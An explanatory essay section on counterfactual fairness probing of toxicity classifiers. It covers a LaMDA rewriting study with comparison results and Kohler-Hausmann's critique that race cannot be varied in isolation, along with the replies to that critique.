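### Counterfactuals written by a language model

A language model can rewrite a whole comment, including its indirect references. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave Google's LaMDA model real comments from a public collection, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In one comment, it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man". At most 10% of annotators had considered each original comment toxic. LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment, and software chose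 the most promising one.

The researchers compared this with three other methods on 200 comments about Islam. Ablation deletes the listed words, substitution replaces them with Christian equivalents, and Polyjuice is an earlier program for generating edited texts. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method produced them. A good counterfactual had to be fluent, stop referring to Islam, keep the original label and stay close to the original meaning. The last column shows how much the good counterfactuals changed the Perspective API score.

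| Method | Good counterfactuals | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 33% | −0.17 |
| Substitution | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 10.5% | too few to analyse |
| LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |

Simple substitution produced good counterfactuals more often than LaMDA did. LaMDA most often failed by leaving some reference to Islam in the text. The two methods had similar success rates on smaller samples of comments about Judaism, transgender people and other LGBQ+ people. A current language model would probably fail less often.

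The changes in score are harder to compare. Fryer and colleagues suggest the rewrites may be more challenging for the classifier, but each method failed on different comments, so each average comes from a different subset. The methods also measure different things. Substitution compares Islam with Christianity, while ablation compares a comment about Islam with one that often mentions no religion at all. If the classifier raised the score for every religion equally, substitution would show no effect and ablation would show a large one. Fryer and colleagues suspect this is part of the explanation. The placeholder had the same problem, since a difference of zero concealed two scores that were both too high.

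Substitution can also show the larger change. For comments about LGBQ+ people, the average change was −0.28 with substitution and −0.25 with LaMDA, although the substitution figure comes from only ten comments.

Free rewriting also makes a change in score harder to interpret. In one comment, LaMDA replaced "Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court". This removed every reference to Islam but also changed the subject from foreign influence to American politics. The study didn't compare such rewrites with ones that left the group unchanged, so it can't separate the effect of changing the group from the effect of changing the subject.

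### Can anyone change only race?

A more basic objection applies to every test of this kind, no matter how good the edits are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race isn't a trait that could change while the rest of the person stayed the same. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and discovers that White New Yorkers get free newspapers and bank loans without collateral.

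The argument starts from the view, accepted by most social scientists, that racial categories come from history and social institutions rather than biology. In the United States, slavery, segregation and immigration law gave skin colour and certain names their significance. If this view is right, an experiment can't measure the effect of "race alone" by removing schooling, neighbourhood and stereotypes, because what remained would no longer be race. Skin colour without that social significance would be like freckles. An employer who rejected people for having freckles would be irrational, but nobody would think a constitutional amendment was needed to prevent it.

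Giving two résumés the same qualifications doesn't make the applicants identical except for race. American schools, for example, are unequal and often segregated, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race.

Kohler-Hausmann still thinks hiring experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. When employers favour Emily over Lakisha, most people recognise discrimination because they already believe that applicants with the same qualifications deserve equal treatment. That belief is a moral judgment about race in America, and randomly assigning names can't establish it.

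Two later papers extend the objection to machine learning. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) criticises causal graphs that treat sex as a separate cause of a person's other features, even though some of those features are part of what the category of sex means. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

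### The reply, and what it concedes

Garg and colleagues reply that they change only the words in a text, not anyone's identity. This is a convincing defence of the measurement, because the difference between two scores does not depend on which theory of sexuality or race is right.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, consider a similar reply about human decision-makers. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman waving a stick and speaking, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. The woman's movements are the same, but observers who notice the hat think they are watching a witch cast a spell, while the others think they are watching someone talk to herself. The anthropologist could measure only the effect of hats and warts, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write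 that this "is just a different study".

Identity terms can change the meaning of the words around them, much as Kohler-Hausmann argues that race changes the meaning of a person's other characteristics. "Black power" and "white power" differ by one word, but they name movements with very different histories, so "power" means something different in each. Because asymmetric pairs arise from this effect, they are more than an occasional problem for the method.

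A substitution effect is the effect of a word. To conclude that a classifier is biased against a group, one must also argue that the word stands for the group in the relevant way and that the two texts deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues accept the second requirement, writing that the direction and degree of asymmetry depend on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the people who use the classifier.

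The size of the effect also depends on what a researcher counts as a confounder. Matching Black and White names on social class makes sense if the aim is to exclude the effect of class. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Black names lead people to make assumptions about class, and argue that such assumptions are often part of perceiving someone's race. On their view, a test with matched names leaves out some of the effect of race. A small effect in that test could mean that the model treats Black and White applicants alike, or that the matching removed the associations that lead it to treat them differently.
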